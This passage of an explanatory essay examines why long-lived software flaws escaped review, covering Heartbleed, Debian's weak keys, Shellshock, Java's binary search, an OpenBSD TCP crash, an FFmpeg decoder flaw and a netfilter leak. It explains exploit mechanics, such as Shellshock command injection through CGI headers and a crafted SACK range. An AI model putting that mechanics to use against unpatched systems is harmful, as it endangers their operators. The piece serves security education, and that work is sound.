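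Fuzzing with Address Sanitizer would also have worked in principle. In 2015 the researcher Hanno Boeck combined it with a fuzzer called american fuzzy lop and found Heartbleed in six hours on modest hardware. Address Sanitizer had been available since 2012, but Boeck cautioned that the fuzzer was little known in early 2014 and did not yet work well with it, so his result is not a fair measure of what testers could have done at the time.

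The evidence best supports missing tests as the explanation for why Heartbleed went unnoticed, since a test that sent one false length would have exposed the flaw whatever the code looked like. The shortage of staff helps to explain why no one had written such a test. The evidence counts most strongly against the allocator as an explanation. Adding more readers like those in Chromium, who open a file to make an unrelated change, would probably have made little difference.

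### Debian's random numbers

A flaw in OpenSSL a few years earlier arose in nearly the opposite way. Debian is a volunteer project that packages Linux and thousands of other programs, and its maintainers often modify the software they package. In 2006, one of them was trying to remove warnings from Valgrind, which had found that OpenSSL's random number generator was using memory that nothing had yet written to. This is usually a mistake, but here it was mostly harmless, because leftover data can't damage a generator that is collecting unpredictable material.

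The maintainer traced the warnings to two lines and asked on OpenSSL's development mailing list about removing them, but admitted not knowing how that would affect the generator. An OpenSSL developer favoured removing them if it helped with debugging, and Debian did so. But one of the lines mixed in almost all of the generator's real randomness. Without it, the main thing that still varied was the process number, which Linux gives to each running program and which normally went no higher than 32,768.

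Encryption keys are safe only if nobody can guess them. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that a few hundred thousand possible keys remained across all types. At ten keys a second, an attacker could generate 300,000 in less than nine hours and then compare them with the keys in use on the internet. The weakness lasted until May 2008.

Like Heartbleed, this flaw was invisible in normal use, because each key looked random and worked. It was visible only in a collection of keys, some of which were identical. Comparing keys for duplicates is a simple test once somebody has thought of it, as is sending a false heartbeat length. If process numbers are spread evenly up to 32,768, a batch of about 215 keys of the same type has an even chance of containing a duplicate.

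The two cases differ in what the reviewers lacked. Henson knew OpenSSL well and had the complete new function to read, so missing context does not explain well why he missed the bug. It is a better explanation for the Chromium engineers, who had no reason to study the heartbeat. At Debian, the person making the change knew that some context was missing and rightly asked the people who had it. They replied by email to a question about debugging, apparently without working out what each line did. Each side could reasonably believe that the other had checked. A stricter procedure would have required an OpenSSL developer to examine the finished change and take responsibility for approving it, instead of relying on an encouraging reply on a mailing list.

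After both Heartbleed and Debian's weak-key bug, repairing the damage took longer than repairing the code because users also had to replace their keys. Durumeric and colleagues found that operators patched Heartbleed faster than they had dealt with Debian's weak keys, but were slower to replace their certificates. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement pointless. The researchers suspect that operators made less effort after Heartbleed because their keys only might have been stolen, whereas every weak Debian key was certainly unsafe.

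### What changed at OpenSSL

In late April 2014, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for neglected projects. According to a press report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's essay at Schneier on Security, 17 companies each pledged $100,000 a year for at least three years, to be divided among OpenSSL and two other projects. The first payments allowed Henson and another developer, Andy Polyakov, to work on OpenSSL full-time. Harris adds that the project later hired several more full-time programmers and reorganised much of its code in 2015.

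Adding staff does not seem to have given each line more attention. Harris found that the library had grown to 495,793 lines by April 2018, an increase of 82% since the Heartbleed release. Version 1.1.0, released in 2016, listed 170 changes from its predecessor, compared with 55 for the release that introduced the heartbeat. Harris attributes part of this growth to the need to give the new programmers work. Developers of the operating system OpenBSD instead made their own copy of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL, and removed 90,000 lines of C in the first week to make it easier to audit.

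OpenSSL also began requiring two committers (people with permission to change the code) to approve each outside contribution. Seggelmann's had needed only one approval. A second reviewer should catch some of what the first misses, but is less likely to catch flaws that both find hard to see.

OpenSSL is a far more settled organisation now than when it accepted the heartbeat code. In 2024 it split its management between a foundation for non-commercial users and a corporation for commercial ones. In April 2025 it released version 3.5, which it committed to support for five years.

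When the developers fixed Heartbleed, they did not fully check even the functions that contained it. OpenSSL later added another missing test to the same two functions, for when the computer runs out of memory. In June 2015, more than a year after the disclosure, a contributor submitted *Patch fixing some heartbeat issues*, which changed how OpenSSL built its own heartbeat requests. Neither problem was comparable to Heartbleed. The project removed the heartbeat in version 1.1.1, released in September 2018.

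## Shellshock: a feature that became a flaw as its uses changed

Heartbleed was a mistake from the start, because the code left out a check that the standard already required. Shellshock (CVE-2014-6271), which became public five months later, is harder to classify. It was a flaw in Bash, a program on most Linux servers and on Macs, and the code behind it was 25 years old. For the first few years, an attacker could have gained very little from the flaw. It became one of the most serious vulnerabilities on the internet because of the software other people later built around Bash.

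### How Bash passed functions to other programs

A shell is a program that runs commands typed by a person or read from a file called a script. Brian Fox wrote the Bash shell in the late 1980s, and Chet Ramey, an early contributor, later became its only maintainer.

An environment variable is a named piece of text that one program passes to the programs it starts, known as its child processes. For example, `LANG=fr_FR` sets French as the preferred language for programs' messages. Programs that don't use `LANG` normally ignore it.

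Bash users can also define functions, which are short groups of commands with a name. A newly started Bash doesn't know the functions of the Bash that started it, so Fox added a way to export them. Environment variables can hold only text, so the parent writes out the function as the text of a variable:

`greet=() { echo hello; }`

When the child starts, it goes through all its variables and treats any value that begins with the four characters `() {` as a function. The code for this was very simple. As Chazelas (2014), in *Shellshock timeline*, explains, it replaced the equals sign with a space and interpreted the result:

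`greet () { echo hello; }`

This is exactly what a user would type to define the function, so Bash needed no separate code for reading exported functions. But the interpreter runs every command in the text it receives, and defining a function is only one command. If the value was `() { echo hello; }; date`, Bash defined `greet` and then ran `date`, which prints the time. It did so at startup, even if nobody ever used `greet`.

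Bash never added anything after the closing brace when it exported a function. *How to do secure coding and create secure software* (Bachmeyer, 2025) gives this as the reason the vulnerable path went unexercised for years. A test that exported a function and checked that it arrived would always have passed.

### From a web request to a command

Web servers made this behaviour dangerous through the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), a convention for passing the details of a web request to the program that will answer it. The details travel in environment variables:

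1. A browser sends a request with several headers, which are lines of text such as `User-Agent: Firefox`.
2. The web server copies that text into a variable called `HTTP_USER_AGENT` and starts the program that produces the page. The server chooses the variable's name, but the visitor chooses its value.
3. That program, or another program that it starts, runs Bash.
4. Bash goes through its variables. If the visitor's text begins with `() {`, Bash interprets it and runs any commands that come after the function.

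The visitor needed no password, and the program that produced the page didn't have to use the header or be written in Bash. Programs in many languages run other programs through the system's default shell, which was Bash on most Linux systems, according to *Quick notes about the bash bug, its impact, and the fixes so far* (2014), a blog post by the security researcher Michal Zalewski. Debian and its offshoot Ubuntu were less exposed because they had switched to a smaller shell, dash, mainly for its speed. Wheeler (2014), in *Shellshock*, counted 14,208 lines of code in dash and 115,715 in Bash.

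Besides web servers, the flaw affected some remote-login systems that restricted users to particular commands, as well as software that used Bash to configure a computer when it joined a network. Attackers soon used the flaw to build a network of hijacked machines.

### Why the date moved to 1989

Early reports, such as *Bash gets shellshocked* (Edge, 2014), dated the code to around 1992. Ramey had told Stéphane Chazelas, who discovered the flaw, that the feature first appeared in version 1.13, and both men had told others that this was around 1993. On 3 October 2014, Chazelas wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, that the feature was definitely not in versions 1.05 or 1.12.

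Eric Kobrin, who worked at the internet company Akamai, had meanwhile found the code in an archived copy of version 1.05. Chazelas, who remembered checking that version and not finding the feature, looked again and corrected himself within about fifteen minutes. The change log that came with version 1.05 contained an entry by Fox for 5 August 1989, "Added exporting of functions", and another recording the release of version 1.03 on 1 September. Kobrin (2014), also in *Shellshock timeline*, then pointed to a public message of 8 September 1989 in which Fox announced the feature and described its format.

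The first date came from the recollections of the two people who knew the flaw best, and both were wrong by several years. An old copy of the source code established the correct date.

The correction also affects how much blame the author deserves. A programmer who added the feature in 1993, the year CGI was introduced, might have been expected to think about web servers, but the author added it in 1989, and the first web server did not begin running until late 1990.

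### What the code's first readers could have checked

Programmers who discussed exporting functions in the 1980s were mostly concerned with compatibility. Forsyth (1987), in *exported functions*, described a version for another shell that stored each function as a separate environment entry. Gwyn (1988), in *ksh script execution*, warned that older shells would crash when they found such an entry. When a user asked for the feature in Breuel, Ramey and Fox's *exportable functions* (1989), Ramey replied that Bash already had it. He considered its format a good compromise because it would not confuse other programs. Neither he nor Fox mentioned that a variable might come from someone hostile.

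That was reasonable at the time, because a person's environment variables normally came from their own session. Someone who could put `date` at the end of a variable could also have typed `date`, so the trick gave them no new power. A reader who checked the code against its purpose would have found that exported functions arrived intact in the child shell.

With CGI, strangers could supply the text of some environment variables. The web server's developers also reasonably assumed that a variable's text does nothing unless a program looks it up by name. Bash was designed for an environment set by a trusted user, but the web server put untrusted text there, and either practice was safe without the other. The catalogue entry reproduced in Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-6271* (2014) defines the flaw partly in these terms. After listing some affected programs, it includes any other situation where the variables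 cross "a privilege boundary" on their way to Bash.

Experts had a further reason to overlook the problem. They already knew that anyone who can set whatever environment variables they like can take over a program, for instance by changing `PATH`, which lists the places where the shell looks for other programs. A report that assumed an attacker controlled the environment would therefore have seemed to describe nothing new. But a web visitor has much less control, since the server fixes the variables' names and the visitor supplies only some of the values. Hours after the disclosure, Weimer (2014) wrote in *CVE-2014-6271* that the vulnerability existed mainly because the variable's name did not matter.

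Bash's developers had considered one kind of untrusted environment. The old code shown in Weimer's later patch did not import functions in "privileged mode", a setting for scripts that run with more authority than the user who started them. A web server doesn't trigger this mode, because its scripts run with the server's own authority.

One could object that the code was already wrong in 1989. Importing a function should only define it, but Bash also ran any commands that followed the definition, which the feature's purpose didn't require. A reader could have noticed this without foreseeing the web, by asking what else the import might do. Bachmeyer uses Shellshock as a counterexample to the idea that a program need not check data that it always writes correctly itself.

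The objection is right that the handling of trailing text was a bug from the beginning. But in most settings in 1989 it was an ordinary bug with no value to an attacker, and a reviewer could have reported it without anyone treating it as urgent. It was also only part of the problem. Even if Fox had made Bash stop at the closing brace, web visitors twenty-five years later could still have sent text of their choice to Bash's parser, the large and complicated part of the program that works out what text means. Ramey's first repair left Bash in this position, and that repair lasted less than a day.

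### How Chazelas found it

Chazelas found the flaw by wondering how a feature had been built, not by reading the code. In July 2014 he had reported a different vulnerability, in a library that most Linux programs use. It also involved environment variables, and some of Bash's design choices made it worse. He then thought about Bash's exported functions, a little-known feature that he partly understood, and realised that if the programmers had built it in the simplest possible way, it would be a big security hole (Chazelas 2014, *Stéphane Chazelas*). On the morning of 12 September he discovered that they had done so.

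He started with an attack in mind, in which an outsider controls a variable's text, and looked for a feature that would make it serious. This was nearly the reverse of the line-by-line reading that uncovered Heartbleed. Someone reading Bash's source code from beginning to end would have had to think of that attack independently, and few security researchers read it at all. Zalewski thought they had ignored it because "no reasonable person would expect it to fail this way". Zalewski had written a lot of Bash code without knowing that functions could be exported, and Wheeler, who had used Bash daily since about 1995, didn't know either.

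### Six patches in eleven days

Chazelas reported the flaw privately to Ramey and to several Linux distributors. Ramey sent them a patch about five hours later, but it was easy to get around. The group spent the following days revising it and discussing, among other things, whether to make broader changes at this stage. They published the result on 24 September, and five more official patches followed:

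| Date in 2014 | Patch to Bash 4.3 | CVE number | What the patch did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | 25 | CVE-2014-6271 | Made Bash stop after the function definition |
| 26 September | 26 | CVE-2014-7169 | Corrected one parser bug |
| 27 September | 27 | None | Kept ordinary variables away from the parser |
| 1 October | 28 | CVE-2014-7186, CVE-2014-7187 | Corrected two memory errors in the parser |
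| 2 October | 29 | CVE-2014-6277 | Corrected the use of memory that nothing had written to |
| 5 October | 30 | CVE-2014-6278 | Corrected a bug that let commands run after the function |

The change log in GNU's *bash-20141003 snapshot* (2014) describes the main part of the first patch as a new setting that made the interpreter return after one command. This removed the error Chazelas had reported, but Bash still parsed every variable whose value began with `() {`, including those from web visitors. About two and a half hours after the announcement, Weimer, who worked on security at the Linux company Red Hat, warned that any bug in the parser could now cause another critical problem.

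Tavis Ormandy of Google published such a bug about seven hours after the announcement. It left text from the variable in the parser, which altered the trusted command that Bash ran next. It was harder to exploit than the original flaw, but it proved that the parser was not safe to expose. Other researchers then found the two memory errors. Zalewski found the last two bugs with american fuzzy lop, a freely available fuzzer that Boeck later used to find Heartbleed. One of them, CVE-2014-6278, was about as serious as the original and again let outsiders run commands on machines with only the first patch.

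These bugs had survived for years but were not especially hard to find. Once people knew that strangers could send text to the parser, ordinary tools uncovered several within days. This fits Raymond's longer wording of Linus's law quite well, since many people worked quickly on a problem after someone had pointed it out. The parser's long clean record had meant little, because hardly anyone had been testing it against an attacker.

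### Removing the exposure

Since patch 27, Bash has instead stored each exported function in a variable whose name begins with `BASH_FUNC_` and ends with `%%`, so `greet` becomes `BASH_FUNC_greet%%`. When Bash starts, it looks for functions only in variables with names of this form. A web server puts a visitor's header in a variable such as `HTTP_USER_AGENT`, so Bash no longer parses the header, whatever text it contains.

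Zalewski suggested a prefix on the day of the disclosure, and Eric Blake suggested on the Bash mailing list that the name be marked in a way no ordinary variable's name could match. Weimer combined the two ideas in a patch on 25 September. Red Hat sent it to customers the next day without waiting for the official version.

Patches that corrected individual bugs could make the exposed parser safe only if the developers found every exploitable bug, and nobody knew how many there were. Patch 27 instead made all of them unreachable from ordinary variables, including those nobody had found. On 1 October, Böck (2014) reported in *more bash parser bugs (CVE-2014-6277, CVE-2014-6278)* that one bug could still crash a fully patched Bash, but that the new names should shield it from attack. The developers could then correct the remaining bugs without having to do so before attackers found them.

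The change also made the code much easier to review. A reviewer can check in a few minutes that the code compares a variable's name with a fixed prefix and suffix before it does anything else, whereas reading thousands of lines of parser code can't establish that the parser handles every hostile input correctly.

This protection works as long as outsiders can't choose the names of variables, so a future program that let them do so would bring back the danger. Wheeler therefore thinks the safest approach is to use the special names and also import functions only when a user asks for them. NetBSD and FreeBSD, two Unix-like operating systems, turned off automatic importing. Christos Zoulas, who wrote that change, thought it unwise to expose the parser to the internet and "debug it live while being attacked".

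Compatibility was the main argument against going that far. Weimer had found that some people used exported functions, especially in programs for testing other software. Ramey was already dealing with complaints about the first patch. He wrote in *CVE-2014-6271* (2014) that the patch's stricter rules for function names had stopped people from exporting functions with names such as `STD::what::does::this::do`.

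Compatibility had also shaped the original design. When Blake proposed marking the variable's name, Ramey (2014), in *Bash-4.3 Official Patch 25*, replied that Bash had once done something similar. It had briefly exported functions under names such as `greet()`, but those names crashed other shells, so the developers went back to ordinary ones. If Bash had kept the unusual names and imported functions only from variables named that way, web visitors could never have reached the parser.

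### Is the shell at fault, or the programs that use it?

Wheeler believes that better documentation would probably have exposed the problem much sooner. Users could learn from the manual that they could export functions, but not how Bash did it. In 2006, a user who had spent about three hours looking for information asked for an addition to the manual, and Chet Ramey answered that the existing text was adequate. That text included a note that a function and a variable with the same name could produce two entries in the environment, but no warning that Bash would examine the text of every variable it received.

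A full description had appeared elsewhere, however, without anyone drawing the conclusion that Chazelas drew. Fox gave the format in his message of 1989. In 2004 a security advisory from the developers of Sudo, a program that lets users run chosen commands with an administrator's authority, explained that Bash searches the environment for values beginning with `()` and turns them into functions. A user could create a function with the same name as a command in an administrator's script, and the script would run the function instead. That attack requires control over the variable's name, which a web visitor doesn't have, and this may be why nobody extended it to web servers. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2004-1051*, the company did not consider it a security issue. Documentation gives reviewers something to check, but finding this flaw took a further idea that an accurate description did not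 supply.

The question of responsibility came up again on the oss-security list in September 2025, in a discussion of whether a program is secure if all its functions are. In *How to do secure coding and create secure software*, Solar Designer (2025), the list's moderator, invented an example in which a shell has a documented way of accepting functions and a web server lets visitors supply them. He asked whether the vulnerability would be in the shell, whose maintainers could reply that it worked as documented. Bachmeyer objected that Shellshock was clearly a vulnerability in Bash, and that he wasn't sure Bash had documented the mechanism. Solar Designer agreed, and said this was why he had invented a different case. His point was that even a documented feature with no mistakes in it could become a vulnerability when combined with something else. Wheeler agreed that the Shellshock bugs had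 been in Bash.

Solar Designer's imaginary shell is a purer example of a flaw between components than Shellshock is. Reviewers could check the shell against its manual and the web server against the CGI convention, and find nothing wrong with either. They would find the problem only if they examined the two together and asked who controls the text that passes between them.

Besides the error over trailing text, there is a practical reason to place the fault for Shellshock in Bash. Sudo's developers responded in 2004 by changing how Sudo cleaned the environment, which protected its users but left Bash as it was. To prevent Shellshock in the same way, the developers of every web server, remote-login program and network tool that might start Bash would have had to learn about Bash's format and filter it out. Ramey could protect all these programs with one change to the shell.

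## Flaws that readers missed in short or carefully audited code

Heartbleed and Shellshock lasted in large part because too few people searched OpenSSL and Bash for vulnerabilities. That doesn't explain four other old flaws well, and each of them was hard to see for a different reason. One was in a 17-line function that follows a famous textbook, one in an operating system known for its security, one in a video decoder that researchers had tested for years, and one in a Linux function that several experts had discussed in detail in 2011.

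### An assumption that nobody wrote down

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the value, and repeats with the other half. Two numbers, `low` and `high`, mark the ends of the part still to be searched. In the standard library of the Java language, this line worked out the middle:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explained how this line of his own code could fail. Java stores each position in 32 binary digits and uses half of the possible patterns for negative numbers, so the largest position is 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program searches between positions 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion:

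1. The sum should be 2,700,000,000, which is too large to store.
2. The sum wraps round, which lowers it by 4,294,967,296 and gives −1,594,967,296.
3. Half of that is −797,483,648.
4. The program tries to read the entry at that position, which doesn't exist. Java stops it with an error, which C would not do.

Bloch's function always started with the whole list, so it would fail even earlier. With 1.5 billion entries, the first midpoint is about 750 million, and if the value is in the upper half, the second sum is about 2.25 billion, which is too large. Lists of fewer than about a billion entries never caused a problem.

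The bug stayed in Java for about nine years, until it broke someone's program and was reported to Sun, the company behind Java. The same mistake was in *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley's well-known 1986 book, even though Bentley had proved his version correct and then tested it. Bentley knew how easily programmers got binary search wrong. He wrote that the first version appeared in 1946, but the first that worked for lists of every length didn't appear until 1962. In Bloch's first algorithms lecture as a doctoral student, Bentley had the whole class write a binary search, and most of the results were broken. A quiz in *Communications of the ACM* presented a series of wrong versions, then invited readers to argue that version 6 was correct.

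Bentley's proof assumed that the line sets the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down. This always holds for whole numbers in mathematics, but on a computer it holds only if the sum of the two ends is small enough to store, a condition the proof did not state. Someone checking the proof step by step would have found every step sound. To find the bug, a reader had to remember the limit on stored numbers and imagine a list long enough for the sum to exceed it.

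According to Bloch, a list long enough to cause the overflow was inconceivable in the 1980s. A list of 2^30 four-byte integers takes up four gibibytes, which is all the memory a program with 32-bit addresses can use. A reviewer who raised the problem in the 1990s might reasonably have been told that nobody would ever have a list that long. The overflow is easy to explain today partly because such lists have become common at companies like Google.

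The bug was hard to repair correctly even once it was known. One safe repair adds half the distance between the ends to the lower end. In the example this is 1.2 billion plus 150 million, or 1.35 billion, and no intermediate result is too large. But Bloch's post also offered a version for C that added the two positions before converting the sum to a type without negative numbers. Within days, OzLabs' *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) objected that this repair missed the root of the problem. Bloch corrected it in February 2008, 20 months after the post appeared, when an engineer at Nokia pointed out that the C standard does not define the result when such a sum overflows.

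Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blamed the bug on languages such as C and Java, whose ordinary integers have a fixed size. In a language whose integers grow as needed, Bentley's proof holds and the line is correct. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the line alone whether it is correct, and also needs to know whether its integers have a fixed size.

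### Two faults that seemed harmless separately

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers make security their main aim. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, cites the project's record of only two remotely exploitable holes in its standard installation in 30 years. In March 2026 the developers fixed a 27-year-old flaw in its networking code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model found the flaw.

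The flaw was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that makes sure all the data sent over a connection arrives. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges those it has received. Under the original rules, a receiver that was missing packet 3 could acknowledge only packets 1 and 2, even if it had packets 4 to 10. The sender would then resend packets 3 to 10. Selective acknowledgement, which OpenBSD added in 1998, lets the receiver also report that it has packets 4 to 10.

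The sending computer keeps a list of holes, which are ranges it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, there is one hole, from 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, with the start and end of a range, OpenBSD does the following:

1. It checks that the end of the range is not beyond the data it has sent.
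2. It goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the range covers.
3. If the range starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, there must be a new gap in between, so it adds a hole and links it to the last one on the list.

The first fault is that the code does not check the start of the range. Carlini and colleagues note that this is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

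The second fault appears if step 2 deletes the only hole and step 3 then tries to add another. With no last hole to link to, the code writes through a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) and the machine crashes. This requires a range that starts at or before the hole and also after the highest acknowledged byte, which looks impossible because the hole is below that byte. A comment in the old code, visible in the patch from OpenBSD (2026), even described the pointer to the last hole as "not NULL".

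The way OpenBSD compares byte numbers makes it possible. The numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero, so a byte numbered 5 may come after one numbered 4,294,967,290. OpenBSD therefore subtracts one number from the other and checks whether the result is positive or negative.

The same method is easier to follow with 8 binary digits, where the numbers run from 0 to 255 and a result from 128 to 255 counts as negative. To compare 5 with 250, the computer subtracts and gets −245, which wraps to 11. That is positive, so 5 comes after 250, which is correct. Now suppose the only hole starts at 10, the highest acknowledged byte is 20, and an attacker sends a range that starts at 140:

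| Comparison | Subtraction | Result in 8 bits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 with the start of the hole | 140 − 10 = 130 | −126 | 140 comes before 10 |
| 140 with the highest acknowledged byte | 140 − 20 = 120 | 120 | 140 comes after 20 |

The computer treats 140 as below 10 and above 20, so it deletes the hole and then tries to add another. The comparison is reliable only when the two numbers are less than half the full range apart, as they always are in normal traffic. Because the code didn't check the start, an attacker could choose a number much further away.

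Random tests would rarely find such a number. In the 8-bit example, only about ten of the 256 possible starts produce the contradiction, because the hole starts ten below the highest acknowledged byte. If that distance were 1,500 bytes in the real system, about one start in three million would produce it. An attacker who understands the comparison can calculate such a start immediately.

A reader who noticed that the start of the range was not checked would probably have concluded, correctly, that a range starting too low did no harm. One who worried about the empty list would have seen that ordinary numbers could not lead to it. To find the crash, a reader had to combine both observations with the limits of the comparison. The two places the developers later changed are about a hundred lines apart in the same function.

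Security researchers had studied this list in 2019. Check Point Research's *TCP SACK security issue in OpenBSD* describes how an attacker could make the list very long by sending many acknowledgements. To insert a hole in the right place, the computer has to step past the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the number of holes. The developers then limited the list to 128 holes, and the notice from OpenBSD (2019) warned that an attacker might temporarily slow the system down. The researchers understood the list and were considering hostile acknowledgements, but they were concerned with how long the list could become, and the crash requires a list with only one hole.

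The code checked the end of a range received from an untrusted source, but not the start. The crash was harder to predict than it looks in hindsight, but Wheeler's checklist of untrusted inputs would have exposed the missing check even to a reader who did not foresee the crash. The fix added a check on the start and another for an empty list, and either would have prevented the crash.

### A later change that made an old fault dangerous

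FFmpeg is a free library for reading and writing audio and video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. Researchers have fuzzed it heavily and written papers on how to fuzz such libraries. Carlini and colleagues reported a 16-year-old flaw in its decoder for H.264, a common video format.

H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups runs of these into slices. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring macroblock, but only if it belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number for every position in the frame. Before decoding, it fills the table with −1 to mark every position as not yet assigned to a slice.

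Each entry in the table has 16 bits and cannot hold negative numbers, so −1 becomes 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits, and the code set no limit on its value. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never reached 65,535.

An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, which makes a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels if each slice contains one macroblock. One of those slices has the number 65,535, which is also the table's placeholder value. The table has one spare entry for each row of the picture, and these entries always keep the placeholder. When the decoder compares slice 65,535 with a spare entry, it finds a match and treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as part of the same slice. According to the description of the repair in FFmpeg's *Commit graph*, this match defeats two separate checks. The decoder then writes outside its buffer.

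Carlini and colleagues trace the placeholder to the commit that introduced the H.264 decoder in 2003, and the vulnerability to a 2010 refactoring, a reorganisation of code that isn't intended to change what it does. The placeholder's value may have changed between those dates. In *r15736* (michael, 2008), the decoder still tests entries in this table against 255, which is how −1 is stored in eight bits.

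Before 2010, someone who noticed the possible collision could have reported a bug, but not a vulnerability. The 2010 change was meant to preserve the decoder's behaviour, and it became dangerous only because of a choice another programmer had made seven years earlier. As in any code review, a reviewer who looked only at the changed code could easily have missed this.

Developers returned to the subject later. In about 2011, a user reported to FFmpeg that video from a program called Bria made the decoder stop with a message about too many slices. Raising a limit from 16 to 32 solved the problem, and the user asked whether the format set a sensible maximum. A developer replied that exceeding the limit should affect only the picture, but the user confirmed that it was fatal. This was a different limit from the one behind the vulnerability, but it shows that people were thinking of dozens of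 slices, not tens of thousands. In 2016, FFmpeg's *Merge commit '7ab5d577'* moved the line that fills the table with −1. The comment beside that line explains that the decoder may access some macroblocks before they are available, so somebody understood what the placeholder was for.

To find the flaw, a reader had to know the size of a table entry, the size of the counter and the number that −1 becomes, and also notice that no code limited the counter. Each fact is simple, but the last concerns missing code, as with the missing upper limit in OpenSSH. The fix adds the limit by rejecting any slice number of 65,535 or more.

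### A failure that needs rare conditions

Netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that filters network traffic, keeps a table of current connections that an administrator can list. In August 2025, Westphal fixed a leak in the function that lists this table and identified a commit from August 2006 as its origin (Westphal 2025, *netfilter*).

The leak involves a reference count, which records how many parts of the kernel are using an object. Each part adds one when it starts using the object and subtracts one when it finishes. When the count reaches zero, the kernel can free the object's memory.

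The function returns a long table in instalments. When it reaches a connection that does not fit in the current instalment, it records that connection and adds one to its reference count so that the kernel can't free it in the meantime. The function starts the next instalment from that connection and subtracts one at the end. The bug occurs when the function stops twice in a row at the same connection, because it adds one each time but subtracts only once. The count then never returns to zero, and the kernel never frees the connection.

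Normally the function can't stop twice at the same connection, because the next instalment begins with that connection and has plenty of room for it. Resizing the table is one way this can fail. The connection may move to another part of the table, so the function lists other connections first, and the instalment may be full again by the time it reaches that one.

The commit that Westphal blamed fixed a deadlock. Netfilter uses a lock to stop two tasks from changing the table at once. The old function could subtract the last reference while holding this lock. The kernel would then try to destroy the connection, which needs the same lock, and would wait forever for itself to release it. McHardy (2006), in *[NETFILTER]: ctnetlink*, solved this by moving the subtraction to after the lock is released. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, says the subtraction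 was removed, but the commit only moved it a few lines down.

The code suggests that the leak may be younger than 19 years. In McHardy's version, the function kept its note of the connection after stopping there a second time, so the next instalment could still subtract the extra reference. By 2025 the function also contained lines for handling a resized table, and these erased the note if it referred to the same connection as before. No later step would then subtract the extra reference. If so, the 2006 code began to leak only when somebody added those lines, which makes this another case of a later change making older code unsafe.

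Experts had examined the counting closely in between. In November 2010, Hemminger (2010, in *netfilter*) proposed a repair for a different problem, in which one task lists a connection while another destroys it, and the repair removed the line that adds one to the count. Two months later another netfilter developer, Neira Ayuso (2011, in *netfilter*), reported occasional crashes and started a 17-message discussion of the function, in which McHardy took part. In February 2011 the developers accepted a patch in which Neira Ayuso restored the line. Fourteen years later, Westphal marked that line as the source of the leak.

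The developers were right to restore the line. Without it, the count could be too low, so the kernel might free a connection that was still in use and then crash. They understood the function very well, but they were investigating crashes, so they were looking for a count that was too low rather than one that was too high, which leaves a connection in memory without causing a crash.

The right test for the leak did not exist until May 2025, although Qu attributes the leak's long life to nobody running it for two decades. Westphal (2025, *selftests*) added it to check, among other things, that the table could be resized while traffic was arriving. In July he extended it to list the table continuously during the resizing (*selftests*), and in August he published the repair. Even with the extended test, he had to run it in a loop for about 20 minutes on average before the leak appeared. If failures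 occur at random with that average, a one-minute run has about a 5% chance of revealing the leak. A developer could easily have run the new test several times, seen it pass and concluded that the code was sound.

A reader can find this bug without waiting for the right timing, but has to follow one connection through two calls of the function and imagine another task resizing the table in between. Westphal's repair removed the need to do this by having the function remember an identifying number, which needs no reference count. He could instead have added a comparison to stop the function from counting the same connection twice. He also noticed that a similar function seemed to have the same fault and planned to make the same repair there.

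### Old flaws are not always serious ones

None of these four flaws was nearly as severe as Heartbleed, although each went undetected for much longer. The bug in Java's binary search stopped a program with an error. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes outside a buffer and crash the program, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to do anything worse with it. The netfilter leak can stop the kernel from closing a network namespace (a separate set of network connections and settings, such as a container uses). Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38721 kernel* (2025) rates it low, while Oracle's *CVE-2025-38721* (2025) rates it moderate.

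| Flaw | Age when repaired | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Java's binary search | About 9 years | A program stops with an error |
| OpenBSD | 27 years | An outsider can crash the machine |
| FFmpeg | 16 years, from an older bug | A crash after a small write outside a buffer |
| Netfilter | 19 years by Westphal's dating | A network namespace never closes |

The OpenBSD flaw is the most serious of the four, though people disagree about how much it mattered. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could crash machines repeatedly and might bring down company networks. The OpenBSD project published its patch as a "reliability fix", and Plura thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice. Both views are reasonable, since a flaw can be dangerous to those who run the system even if nobody has used it. The flaw did not let attackers steal data or take control, as Shellshock, which was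 nearly as old, did.

These four examples were chosen because they are instructive, so they can't show whether old flaws are usually mild. If they are, one reason may be that people are more likely to notice a flaw with dramatic effects. The rare triggers that hid these flaws from readers also limited the damage they caused by accident. Rare triggers offer much less protection against an attacker who knows them, as the OpenBSD calculation shows.

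### How hindsight misleads

Flaws are harder to find than explanations make them seem. A reader of this account of FFmpeg knows from the start that the placeholder matters, but someone reading the decoder in 2015 would have seen it among thousands of other details, nearly all of them harmless.

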